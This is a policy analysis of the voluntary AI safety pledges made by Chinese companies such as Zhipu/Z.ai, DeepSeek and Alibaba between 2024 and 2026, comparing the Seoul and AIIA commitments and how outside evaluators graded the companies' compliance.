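# Voluntary AI safety commitments by Chinese companies

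## The Seoul commitments and the Chinese companies that signed them, 2024 to 2025

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a company's public promise, not backed by law, about how it will test, restrict or disclose its models. Any force it has comes from outsiders comparing the promise with the company's conduct, which they can do only if the promise is specific. Chinese developers have made several such promises since May 2024, some to foreign governments and some to a Chinese industry body.

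Promises from China matter partly because of how Chinese companies distribute their models. Many of the strongest Chinese models have open weights, meaning that the developer posts the model's parameters for download and then cannot control who uses or modifies them. Anyone with some skill can train the safeguards away, so a developer that means to hold back a dangerous model has to decide before uploading it. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes global adoption of these models as widespread, and China Daily, reporting on the International AI Safety Report 2026, said that some trail the leading closed models by less than a year. Safety promises made only by Western companies would not cover these models. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) makes roughly this argument, that such promises are of limited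 use without one of the two countries that matter most at the frontier.

### What Chinese law already requires

China also has binding rules on generative AI, but they address other dangers. The *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (Interim Measures, 2023), from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, cover anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people must register with the Administration and pass a security assessment before launch. *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, likens the process to licensing. The company runs its model against a bank of test questions, regulators get access to the model before the public does, and both the provincial and the national office must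 approve. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) notes that failure to register can keep a product off the market. By the end of 2024 companies had registered 302 services, 238 of them that year. The total had reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the Administration's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

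The test questions deal mainly with content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and commercial violations. A national standard of April 2025 lists 31 categories of risk under headings such as content safety, individual rights and service reliability. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) reviewed these instruments and concluded that they mainly target content and security harms, and much less catastrophes. Chinese standards bodies have written about AI that helps someone build a biological weapon or that escapes human control, but only in non-binding guidance. The Interim Measures also do not apply to a company that develops a model but offers no service to the mainland public. The Seoul commitments address the severe risks that the registration process mostly does not cover.

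### What the signatories promised

The AI Seoul Summit of 21 and 22 May 2024 was the second in a series of international meetings that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The British and South Korean governments hosted the summit and announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the "Seoul commitments") there. The idea came from policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted (*From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025).

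AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, holds a copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In the opening paragraph, each company makes its central commitment, which is to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. A safety framework is a published document in which a company states which severe risks it tests for, what level of risk it considers unacceptable, and what it does when a model nears that level.

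Eight numbered paragraphs set out the commitments behind the framework. First, a company assesses the risks of a model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment covers what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. The company should also consider, as appropriate, the results of outside evaluations and of its home government's tests.

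The company then sets thresholds, which are the stated levels of capability or risk at which it must add safeguards or hold a model back. Signatories agree to say at what point a severe risk would become intolerable unless reduced, explain how they chose that point, give specific examples, and monitor how close their models come to it. Most published frameworks describe dangerous capabilities and compare test results against them, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. For example, a company might set its threshold at a model that could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. It would then need a test for that ability, a score that counts as too close, and a plan for what to do if a model reaches that score.

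The next two paragraphs of the commitments cover the plan. Companies agree to explain how they will choose and apply mitigations that keep risk under the threshold, such as changing the model's behavior or protecting its unreleased weights from theft. They also agree to set out what they will do if a model reaches the threshold anyway. They may continue developing and deploying it only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve that, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

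In the remaining commitments, companies agree to keep investing in their ability to carry out the earlier ones, to assign staff and resources to this work, to report publicly on their progress, and to explain what part outsiders play in checking them. They may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but they should still share those details with trusted parties such as their home governments. A separate list of good practices includes red-teaming by company staff and outsiders, which means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully. The list also includes cybersecurity, rewards for people who report flaws, ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images, and public reporting of what models can and cannot do.

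Anyone can check whether a company published a framework by February 2025, but very little else in the Seoul commitments can be checked this way. The promise to withhold a dangerous model sounds much more serious, but it depends on the framework, because nobody can say that a model crossed a threshold its developer never stated. The drafters seem to have understood this, since they added that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Even so, each company judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the text names no inspector or penalty.

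The definition of "frontier AI" also gives companies a way to avoid the commitments, which apply only to highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A developer some months behind the leaders could argue that it has no such model and so has no obligations yet. The wording permits this argument, though it would be strained coming from a company that had just signed a document about frontier AI.

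Testing before release matters more for a company that releases open weights than for one that keeps its model on its own servers. A company that hosts its model can notice misuse, tighten its filters and withdraw the model. None of this works on copies that people have already downloaded, and the promise to protect *unreleased* weights no longer applies after an open release. A serious framework for such a company would therefore require it to test, before release, versions of the model altered as a determined user might alter them. The Seoul text does not explicitly require this, although its general requirement to consider foreseeable misuse probably covers it.

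*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published after Seoul against 65 criteria. It found their commitments vague enough that it was hard to predict what a company would do, or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its word.

### Zhipu AI, the only Chinese name in May 2024

Sixteen companies signed at first. They included most of the well-known American developers, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. The only Chinese company among them was Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, a start-up that, according to Singer, had the third-largest market share among Chinese suppliers of language models to businesses.

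The organisers had wanted more Chinese companies to sign. Singer reports that they approached Chinese companies before the summit, once they saw how much the commitments would need support from the second frontier power. Only Zhipu signed, though Singer cautions that the others were not necessarily uninterested. Singer does not say which companies the organisers approached or what reasons the companies gave for not signing.

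Zhipu signed the company commitments, but China did not join the Seoul Declaration that governments issued at the same summit. China had joined the Bletchley declaration in 2023 and would sign the Paris statement in 2025. It was also not among the 27 nations that, according to the law firm Freshfields, agreed on the final day to work towards shared risk thresholds. China's absence is slightly awkward for a Chinese signatory because, under the company commitments, firms are expected to set their thresholds with input from home governments "as appropriate".

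Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, contributed a statement to the UK government's official announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Zhang wrote that artificial general intelligence could transform many aspects of life and that with it "comes the crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety". He also called for strong measures to align AI systems with human values, but did not mention thresholds, a framework or the Paris date. The omissions may mean little, since most of the executives quoted were just as general. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, did say that the company looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in France, but Inflection, like Zhipu, never appeared among the companies with a published framework.

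Chinese experts welcomed the announcement. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University called it a significant step for public transparency about risk management. Zeng Yi, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, said the commitments needed support in action as well as in principle, and that companies' thresholds should be compatible with one another. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, said regulation would have to accompany the voluntary commitments.

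Zhipu was open in China about having signed. In June 2024, a few weeks after Seoul, Zhang Peng brought this up at the Beijing Academy of AI's conference, where the heads of four Chinese start-ups spoke about safety.

### Two late additions and the Paris deadline

On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the British government added the American chip designer Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, to the list of signatories. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, described MiniMax as a company backed by Alibaba and Tencent that develops multimodal models and character-based chatbots, and 01.AI as a company founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee that specialises in open-source language models. The change log on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows no additions after that day, which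 leaves DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent outside the Seoul commitments.

Zhipu had nearly nine months to write a safety framework, which it had to publish by 10 February 2025. The framework had to set out thresholds for severe risks, the mitigations the company would use and the procedure it would follow if those failed. MiniMax and 01.AI had to publish frameworks with the same contents. The commitments include no extension for companies that join late, so read literally, they gave these two companies three days. It would be fairer to give them some months.

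Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI did not publish safety frameworks by the deadline. In March, a month after the Paris summit, METR (2025) counted twelve developers with published frameworks, none of them Chinese. The twelve included Nvidia and Magic, which had joined the commitments on the same day as MiniMax and 01.AI. METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists the three Chinese companies among the signatories that had not yet published a framework. It credits two other companies with partial efforts, but none of the Chinese three. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reached the same conclusion about the Chinese companies later in 2025.

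Mistral AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi appear in the same part of METR's index as the Chinese companies. Counting IBM and Samsung, eight of the twenty signatories had no framework for severe risks, including all three from China and five of the seventeen from elsewhere. Three companies are too few to support a general conclusion about Chinese corporate behaviour. Zhipu's lack of a framework is still hard to excuse, given how long it had and how readily its chief executive cited the commitments.

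The three companies may have tested their models for severe risks in private, but without published thresholds, nobody outside them could tell what result would have stopped a release. They faced no formal consequence for missing the deadline because the Seoul text provides for none, and the Paris summit did not add one. The summit's final statement, which China signed but the United States and Britain did not, dealt mostly with AI development. Concordia AI judged in *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) that the meeting had failed to produce concrete safety protocols of the kind agreed at Bletchley and Seoul.

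### The alliance, the academy and the ministry

By then most of the large Chinese developers had made safety promises through a domestic channel, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry consortium that works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In December 2024 AIIA announced a set of AI safety commitments with seventeen signatories, including Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. AIIA's secretariat is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes as central to national AI standards, safety evaluations and corporate commitments. In 2024 CAICT published reports that discussed chemical, biological and nuclear misuse and loss of control, and it launched a safety benchmark with AIIA that dealt mostly with ethics, data security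 and content. The ministry is separate from the Cyberspace Administration, so a pledge to AIIA is not part of the registration process. Such pledges can still foreshadow law, and Singer traces China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes back to recommendations and a joint pledge that AIIA working groups, led by CAICT officials, drew up in 2019 and 2020.

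## The industry alliance's pledges of December 2024 and their extension in July 2025

The AIIA commitments consist of a preamble and six paragraphs. Seventeen companies endorsed them on 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI. AGORA holds an English translation, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which lists the signatories by their registered company names. Some are hard to recognise in translation. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", 01.AI as "Zero One Everything" and MiniMax as "Xiyu". ByteDance is listed only through its cloud subsidiary, Volcano Engine.

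The signatories were the large technology groups Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent; the start-ups DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI; the older AI companies 4Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime; the security company 360; and the state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom. Singer calculated that most companies making powerful generative models had by then signed either this text or the Seoul commitments.

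Two well-known Chinese developers, StepFun and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, had signed neither the December 2024 pledges nor their July 2025 extension. StepFun's leaders don't seem indifferent to AI safety, though. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference lists StepFun co-founder Zhu Yibo among the signatories of the Shanghai Consensus, a statement in which scientists called for verifiable red lines on AI behaviour.

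### The six commitments

Researchers usually judge promises like these by what companies disclose. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed rubric for eight American commitments and scores 16 companies on their public conduct. The AIIA text has no such rubric, so readers have to work out from the wording of each promise what would count as keeping it.

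Under the first commitment, a company names a leader responsible for AI safety, sets up a specialised team and manages risk from development through deployment. It documents how it identifies and reduces risks, sets "realistic safety risk baselines" and takes appropriate measures when it releases open-source models. An organisation chart and a written procedure would show that most of this exists. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (AI safety governance research report, 2026) mentions governance bodies at Tencent and Alibaba and China Mobile's risk guidelines. In October 2026 Concordia AI covered a new safety department at ByteDance. It is harder to find out whether such a team can stop a release. CAICT acknowledges that AI safety usually belongs to one business unit, which struggles to get the rest of a large group to act.

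The second commitment is to have dedicated experts red-team each model before the company releases or updates it. For large models, companies give priority to testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A test report that predates the release and gives the methods and results would be good evidence of compliance. But the text sets no pass mark, and the fields it names suggest that the drafters were thinking mainly of customers who need correct answers. Incorrect answers are a real problem. In CAICT's own tests, language models produced false or unfaithful output more than 10% of the time, and models that also handle images or audio did so more than 30% of the time. But accuracy has little to do with whether a model could help someone make a weapon. AIIA's safety benchmark could supply a common test, and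 its 2025 revision added a category for frontier risks, but signatories do not promise to use it.

Under the third commitment, companies agree to adopt data protection policies and check for data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupted material in the training data to change how a model behaves. They also agree to encrypt operational data, restrict access to it and prevent models from revealing trade secrets, private information or files that users have uploaded. Outsiders can test part of this by trying to extract such information from a model, but only an auditor with access to company systems could confirm the rest. A lack of reported leaks is weak evidence of compliance, since companies do not always notice leaks or report them.

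The fourth commitment, on infrastructure, commits companies to monitoring the hardware and software on which they run AI and to carrying out regular penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses. They also prepare an emergency plan that assigns responsibility and provides for improvements afterwards. Audit results and incident reports would be the natural evidence of compliance. CAICT's examples of relevant work include iFlytek's audits of the code of its training platform and service interfaces, and a Tencent laboratory's scanner that covers 30 kinds of AI component.

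These measures do much less for models that run on other people's computers. CAICT describes a flaw in Ollama, a program for running downloaded models. By default, Ollama left a network port open without authentication, so an attacker could reach privately hosted copies of DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek could have missed this flaw even after testing its own servers thoroughly.

The fifth commitment, on transparency, is the easiest to check. Companies pledge to disclose their safety measures, describe what each model can do, where it is suitable and what its limitations are, and inform the public of potential risks. Anyone can read a model's documentation and see whether it covers these points. But the text allows companies to give the warnings in "model documentation, service agreements, or others" and sets no minimum level of detail, so a few general sentences in the terms of service might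 be enough.

The sixth commitment is to advance frontier safety research. Signatories pledge to assess risks, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements", in new applications such as agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for a user) and embodied AI, which includes robots. They also pledge to share their findings with the public. Published papers are the obvious evidence that a company is doing this, and some signatories do publish. In January 2025, for example, researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy released a paper on using debate between two strong models to help a weaker one supervise them. A company can keep this commitment without applying any of the research to its products.

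### Risk baselines and Seoul's thresholds

The AIIA commitments differ most from the Seoul commitments in two words of the first AIIA commitment, "realistic" and "baselines". A company might find, shortly before release, that its new model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen.

If the company had signed and followed the Seoul commitments, it would already have published a threshold for this risk. It would have to withhold the model if its safeguards could not bring the risk below that threshold, and outsiders could object if it released the model anyway.

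A company that had signed only the AIIA commitments would have a safety team, a red-teaming result and a baseline of its own choosing. The commitments describe this baseline as 符合实际需求, roughly "in line with actual needs", without specifying whose needs. It need not cover pathogens or any other severe risk. The company would have promised to disclose its safety measures in general, but would not have specifically promised to disclose the baseline. It would also have promised to have measures for reducing risk, but the commitments do not specify what happens if those measures fail. The company could still release the model without clearly breaking any of the commitments.

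CAICT's 2026 report suggests how the drafters understand baselines in practice. As an example of a company setting its own bottom lines, it cites Alibaba's compliance requirements for personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. For company criteria on frontier risks, it cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and gives no example from a signatory.

The Seoul commitments also let companies set their own thresholds, so a company could set one too high for any model to reach. The three Chinese companies that eventually signed them all missed the deadline for a framework, so none had yet set a threshold under the stricter wording. Still, the stricter wording makes failures easier to see. Everyone could see that Zhipu had missed a date, but it's hard to imagine an equally visible breach of the AIIA's first commitment, unless a company had no safety staff at all.

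The Chinese text is broader in other respects. Two of its six commitments are about data and infrastructure, which the Seoul text treats mostly as matters of cybersecurity and protecting unreleased weights. It also covers open-source releases, which the Seoul text does not. Singer points out that Chinese products are especially competitive in open source. The open-source provision may be the most important line in the document for a company that publishes its weights, but it requires only "appropriate" measures and does not mention testing whether users could remove the safeguards.

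### Why the texts differ, and whether pledges become rules

Singer thinks the drafters modeled the pledges on the Seoul commitments, since some of the language is identical. In Singer's view, China often prepares to join an international effort by first launching a domestic version in its own political terms. In 2023, for example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration. Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments in Paris, but only MiniMax and 01.AI did.

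Singer tentatively suggests an economic reason for the missing red lines. The government wanted AI to drive growth, and it wanted to reassure an industry that still remembered the crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic. Limits that could stop a product might have worried companies. This is plausible, but the mix of signatories may also explain the omission. A telephone carrier or a face-recognition company has good reason to promise data security but little use for a threshold on biological weapons, so the pledges may cover only what was relevant to all seventeen signatories.

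Singer also argues that the commitments could foreshadow regulation, as AIIA's earlier work did for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that happened again, companies would have a practical reason to take the commitments seriously, since following them would help prepare for the law. But there are only two precedents, and both concern products that show content to the public, an area Chinese regulators already watched closely. They are weaker evidence of whether a promise on frontier risks would become binding.

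Technical standards are a more modest route. CAICT reports that it is leading work on an industry standard for managing the risks of AI systems, with requirements for a company's organisation, procedures and risk controls. The first commitment covers largely the same subjects. The standard might not be binding, but it could give auditors specific requirements to check.

### The 2025 commitments framework

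The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched a revised text of the pledges on 26 July 2025, at a session on development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. CnAISDA is a network of existing Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. A government official said at the session that the institutions had founded it with government support. It had introduced itself in Paris that February as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, concluded that its main function was to represent China abroad and that it did not appear set up to test models itself. According to AI Frontiers, it still had no dedicated staff or budget later that year.

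CAICT led the drafting, and its president, Yu Xiaohui, released the text with representatives of Tsinghua, the Shanghai laboratory and another think tank under the industry ministry. The security news site Secrss republished CAICT's statement with the full text in Chinese and English. The preamble differs slightly between the two. In Chinese, self-discipline is key to winning the trust of society, while in English it is a foundation for "gaining the trust of the international community". The English wording suits a network whose main audience is foreign.

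The first five commitments are essentially the same as in 2024. Under a new seventh commitment, companies pledge to take part in international dialogue on AI safety, share their experience of assessing and reducing risks, and support public education and training. They could meet much of this commitment by attending conferences. Publishing their evaluation methods would be more useful, but the text does not require it.

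The sixth commitment changed more. Companies now promise to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent abuse "in high-risk scenarios". The drafters removed the references to agents, embodied AI and their "uncontrollable elements". The old wording loosely covered the possibility of a system escaping control, whereas the new wording is about people misusing it. Concordia AI judged that the revision put slightly more emphasis on frontier safety but left the risks undefined. Yu warned at the same session about misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which may indicate what CAICT has in mind, but the commitment does not mention them.

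The drafters had more precise examples to draw on. According to AI Frontiers, CnAISDA's founding document called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. At the same conference, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the institutions behind the new text, published a risk management framework with red lines and warning indicators for biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks, self-replication and several other dangers. Companies could have promised to adopt that framework or write their own version, but the new text left them with the "realistic" baselines of 2024.

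### What the companies disclosed

CAICT followed up on the original commitments. Concordia AI reported that CAICT asked signatories to submit details by 15 March 2025, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety evaluations. CAICT also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, citing the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Seoul text, by contrast, gave no organisation the job of collecting answers.

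The results appeared in July 2025 on a website that CAICT and AIIA had set up. According to CAICT, eighteen companies disclosed 43 practices under the six commitments, including team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. Concordia AI looked at the site that month and found brief, rather generic summaries of common practices, without details of what individual companies did. CAICT's 2026 report does not name the eighteen companies, and a search did not find their individual submissions. The exercise has therefore been of little help so far to outsiders trying to check a particular company.

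No one had confirmed that the disclosures were true. CAICT's July 2025 statement listed test verification as one of the next steps. Its January 2026 report still described this as future work, suggesting that controlled trials and cooperation with third parties could ensure that companies' disclosures were accurate and effective in practice.

### Was DeepSeek missing in 2025?

Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in AI Frontiers that some key stakeholders, notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". That sounds as though DeepSeek signed in 2024 and declined to sign again in 2025. One reader called this highly misleading, saying that the 2025 text was a plan for AIIA's future work, that there was nothing yet for companies to sign, and that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they were carrying out the 2024 commitments.

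The members of CnAISDA who launched the 2025 text were research institutions and think tanks, and CAICT's statement doesn't list companies that signed or declined. It says that CAICT will work with "signatory companies" to put the framework into practice, which presumably means those that had signed the AIIA commitments. CAICT's 2026 report also counts signatories only for the 2024 text. Although the 2025 text is written as a set of promises and describes itself as a code of conduct, without a list of companies that signed it, the fact that DeepSeek isn't named as a signatory means very little.

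Whether DeepSeek disclosed its practices is harder to establish. If all eighteen companies that did so were signatories, at least thirteen were among the original seventeen, because only five others had joined by then. DeepSeek, an original signatory, more likely than not disclosed its practices, but up to four of the original signatories may have disclosed nothing, and CAICT's report does not rule out that DeepSeek was one of them. There is no sign that DeepSeek withdrew from the 2024 commitments.

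The five new signatories, whose names Concordia AI found on the July 2025 website, were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecommunications equipment maker ZTE. They brought the total to 22, but none of them is a leading developer of frontier models, and Moonshot and StepFun had still not signed. CAICT gave the same total in January 2026. Concordia AI's newsletter had no headlines about further signatories between May and October 2026, although it might not have given a small addition a headline.

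In July 2026, according to Sina's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026), 31 companies including Tencent, Baidu and Meituan became the first signatories of a separate self-discipline pact on how AI agents handle personal information. The pact covers one of the technologies that the 2025 commitments framework no longer mentions, but it addresses privacy, not loss of control.

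## How outsiders judged the companies, 2025 to 2026

CAICT could ask the signatories for details of their safety work, but outsiders mostly had to rely on what the companies published. In October 2025 Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in AI Frontiers that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled their promises, and called compliance worldwide "patchy". Their article is a commentary and has no scoring method, but the central promise, to publish a safety framework, is easy to check without one.

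Outside tests can provide evidence that doesn't depend on a company's cooperation. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI tested Chinese and foreign models for frontier risks, using evaluation software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Before that, Chinese evaluators had paid little attention to dangers such as strategic deception or help with biological weapons. Such tests can reveal that a model is dangerous, but not whether its developer knew or what result would have led the developer to hold it back.

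### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, benchmark results and news reports, and sent each company 35 questions. Z.ai answered, while Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not.

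Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, which the institute had divided into 37 indicators. The panel included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zeng Yi, who had said in 2024 that the Seoul commitments needed to be backed by action. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the grades for each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score. On its scale, 4.0 is an A, 1.0 is a D and 0 is an F. The table below also gives the overall scores from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025).

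| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 | Risk assessment, July 2026 | Current harms, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 (D-) | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 (D-) | D- | F | C- |
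| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F |

The Chinese companies scored well below the three leaders, but nationality doesn't explain the lowest scores. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral both scored below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, so the institute showed reviewers passages from the AIIA commitments instead, noting that they were only for reference. Reviewers gave a little credit for signing, though one dismissed such commitments as "generic". Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received slightly more credit because reviewers recognised that they had dedicated safety teams. Z.ai reported a Safety Center with at least ten technical staff who work on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing a model's safeguards.

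The grades understate the importance of publishing a framework. xAI, which had published one, received a D, only one step above the D- given to Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had none. xAI's framework didn't say who decides whether to release a model, but it did set numerical thresholds. Outsiders can compare xAI's releases with those thresholds, and they have nothing similar for the Chinese companies.

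Changes between the two editions are hard to interpret because two reviewers left the panel, one joined, and the institute added two indicators. A drop of a tenth or two may mean little. DeepSeek's score more than halved, which is harder to attribute to a change of panel. The reviewers assessed DeepSeek's V3.2 model because the company released V4 after the institute had chosen its companies.

The two Chinese companies with passing grades, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, did much better on measured safety than on disclosure. All three Chinese companies received an F in risk assessment, where reviewers look at the tests that companies disclose. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a C- in current harms, ahead of Meta and xAI. That category relies largely on safety benchmarks and reported incidents. Reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than expected and praised it for disclosing its models'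 tendencies to misbehave. DeepSeek also did poorly on the benchmarks, so its lack of disclosure alone doesn't explain its F.

The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. It also has to assume that what companies report is true. The index's most useful evidence on Z.ai is what the company said about itself, so both problems affect it.

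### Z.ai's missing framework

The Future of Life Institute has given conflicting accounts of whether Z.ai kept its central promise from Seoul, which was to publish a safety framework. In a grading sheet from November 2025, the institute listed the framework as published, with implementation in progress, but in July 2026 it listed the framework as not published.

In the 2026 survey, Z.ai gave the status of its framework as "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The November entry was probably a mistake. It gives no source, and METR's index had listed Z.ai among the companies without a framework. The Future of Life Institute also advised Z.ai in December 2025 to publicise its full framework, which it would have had little reason to do if the company had just done so. The entry's wording closely matches another answer option in the institute's questionnaire, "Published & Implementation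 in progress", so Z.ai may have picked that option in 2025 and the institute's staff may have copied it.

By its own account, Z.ai had not published a framework more than fourteen months after the Paris deadline. The index doesn't cover MiniMax or 01.AI, so the evidence on them comes from the AI Frontiers article and METR's list. All of this evidence predates DeepSeek's release policy and Z.ai's delay of its GLM-5.3 model.

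Z.ai's other answers suggest that it does more in private than it publishes. It told the Future of Life Institute that it has a written policy of notifying a regulator if tests show that a model exceeds the company's threshold for unacceptable risk. If so, Z.ai presumably has such a threshold, which it promised at Seoul to publish. It also reported that it had tested its ability to roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours, had held an emergency drill in the past year and had round-the-clock contacts with government agencies, though such preparations do little for models with open weights.

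The survey also asked whether companies had trained a copy of the model to excel at dangerous tasks before release, a test that matters especially for open weights. Z.ai said it had done this in one area, deception and autonomy, but did not select biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. OpenAI reported it had run such tests for biology and cyberattacks on its open-weight model, gpt-oss, and had published the findings.

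Cyberattacks are an awkward omission. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and concluded that it probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at the time of its release. It was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February 2026, and well behind the best closed American models. CAISI measured capability, so its results aren't evidence that Z.ai skipped its own tests, and the company may have tested GLM-5.2 more widely than the model it described in the survey. But a published cyber threshold would have been useful for a model like this, because outsiders could have compared CAISI's results with it.

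### What SemiAnalysis counted

An October 2026 count by SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, covers more companies in less depth. The firm reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, the researchers could match published safety results to only 31 specific models. Results for nine models, or 1.1% of the total, were available by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably came with some safety information, but no result for a particular model.

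These figures cover only the public record, and companies may have run many more tests in private. Some almost certainly did, at least for the security assessments that Chinese regulators require. The results of those assessments for each model aren't public.

The total of 857 models also makes the percentage hard to interpret. It averages about 95 per company, which must include many smaller or specialised versions alongside the flagships. If a developer releases one large model and nine smaller versions, and publishes thorough tests of only the large one, counting each version separately gives it a disclosure rate of 10%, even though it has tested the model most likely to be dangerous. But people can download and modify each open-weight version separately, and results for one don't necessarily apply to the others. A count limited to flagships, or weighted by capability, would be a better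 measure of disclosure about severe risks.

Seven of the nine developers had signed the AIIA commitments: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Z.ai. The 3.6% figure doesn't measure their compliance with the transparency pledge, because the count starts in 2021, almost four years before the pledge, and includes Moonshot and StepFun, which hadn't signed. Signatories also didn't pledge to publish test results, so a company could publish none and still argue that it had complied.

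The 813 models without any safety disclosure are a bigger problem for the signatories. Even if all 44 of the other models came from signatories after December 2024, and those seven companies released only 200 models in that time, 78% of their releases would have had no safety disclosure that SemiAnalysis could find. The companies could reply that their general terms of service cover every model. That would satisfy a loose reading of the pledge, but it would tell users little about the model they downloaded.

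A proper test of compliance would check what safety information came with each signatory's releases since 24 December 2024. The nine results available by launch are the closest thing in the SemiAnalysis count to public evidence of compliance with the AIIA's separate promise to red-team models before release. A result that appears later can still warn users, but it doesn't show the public that the developer checked an open-weight model before uploading it.

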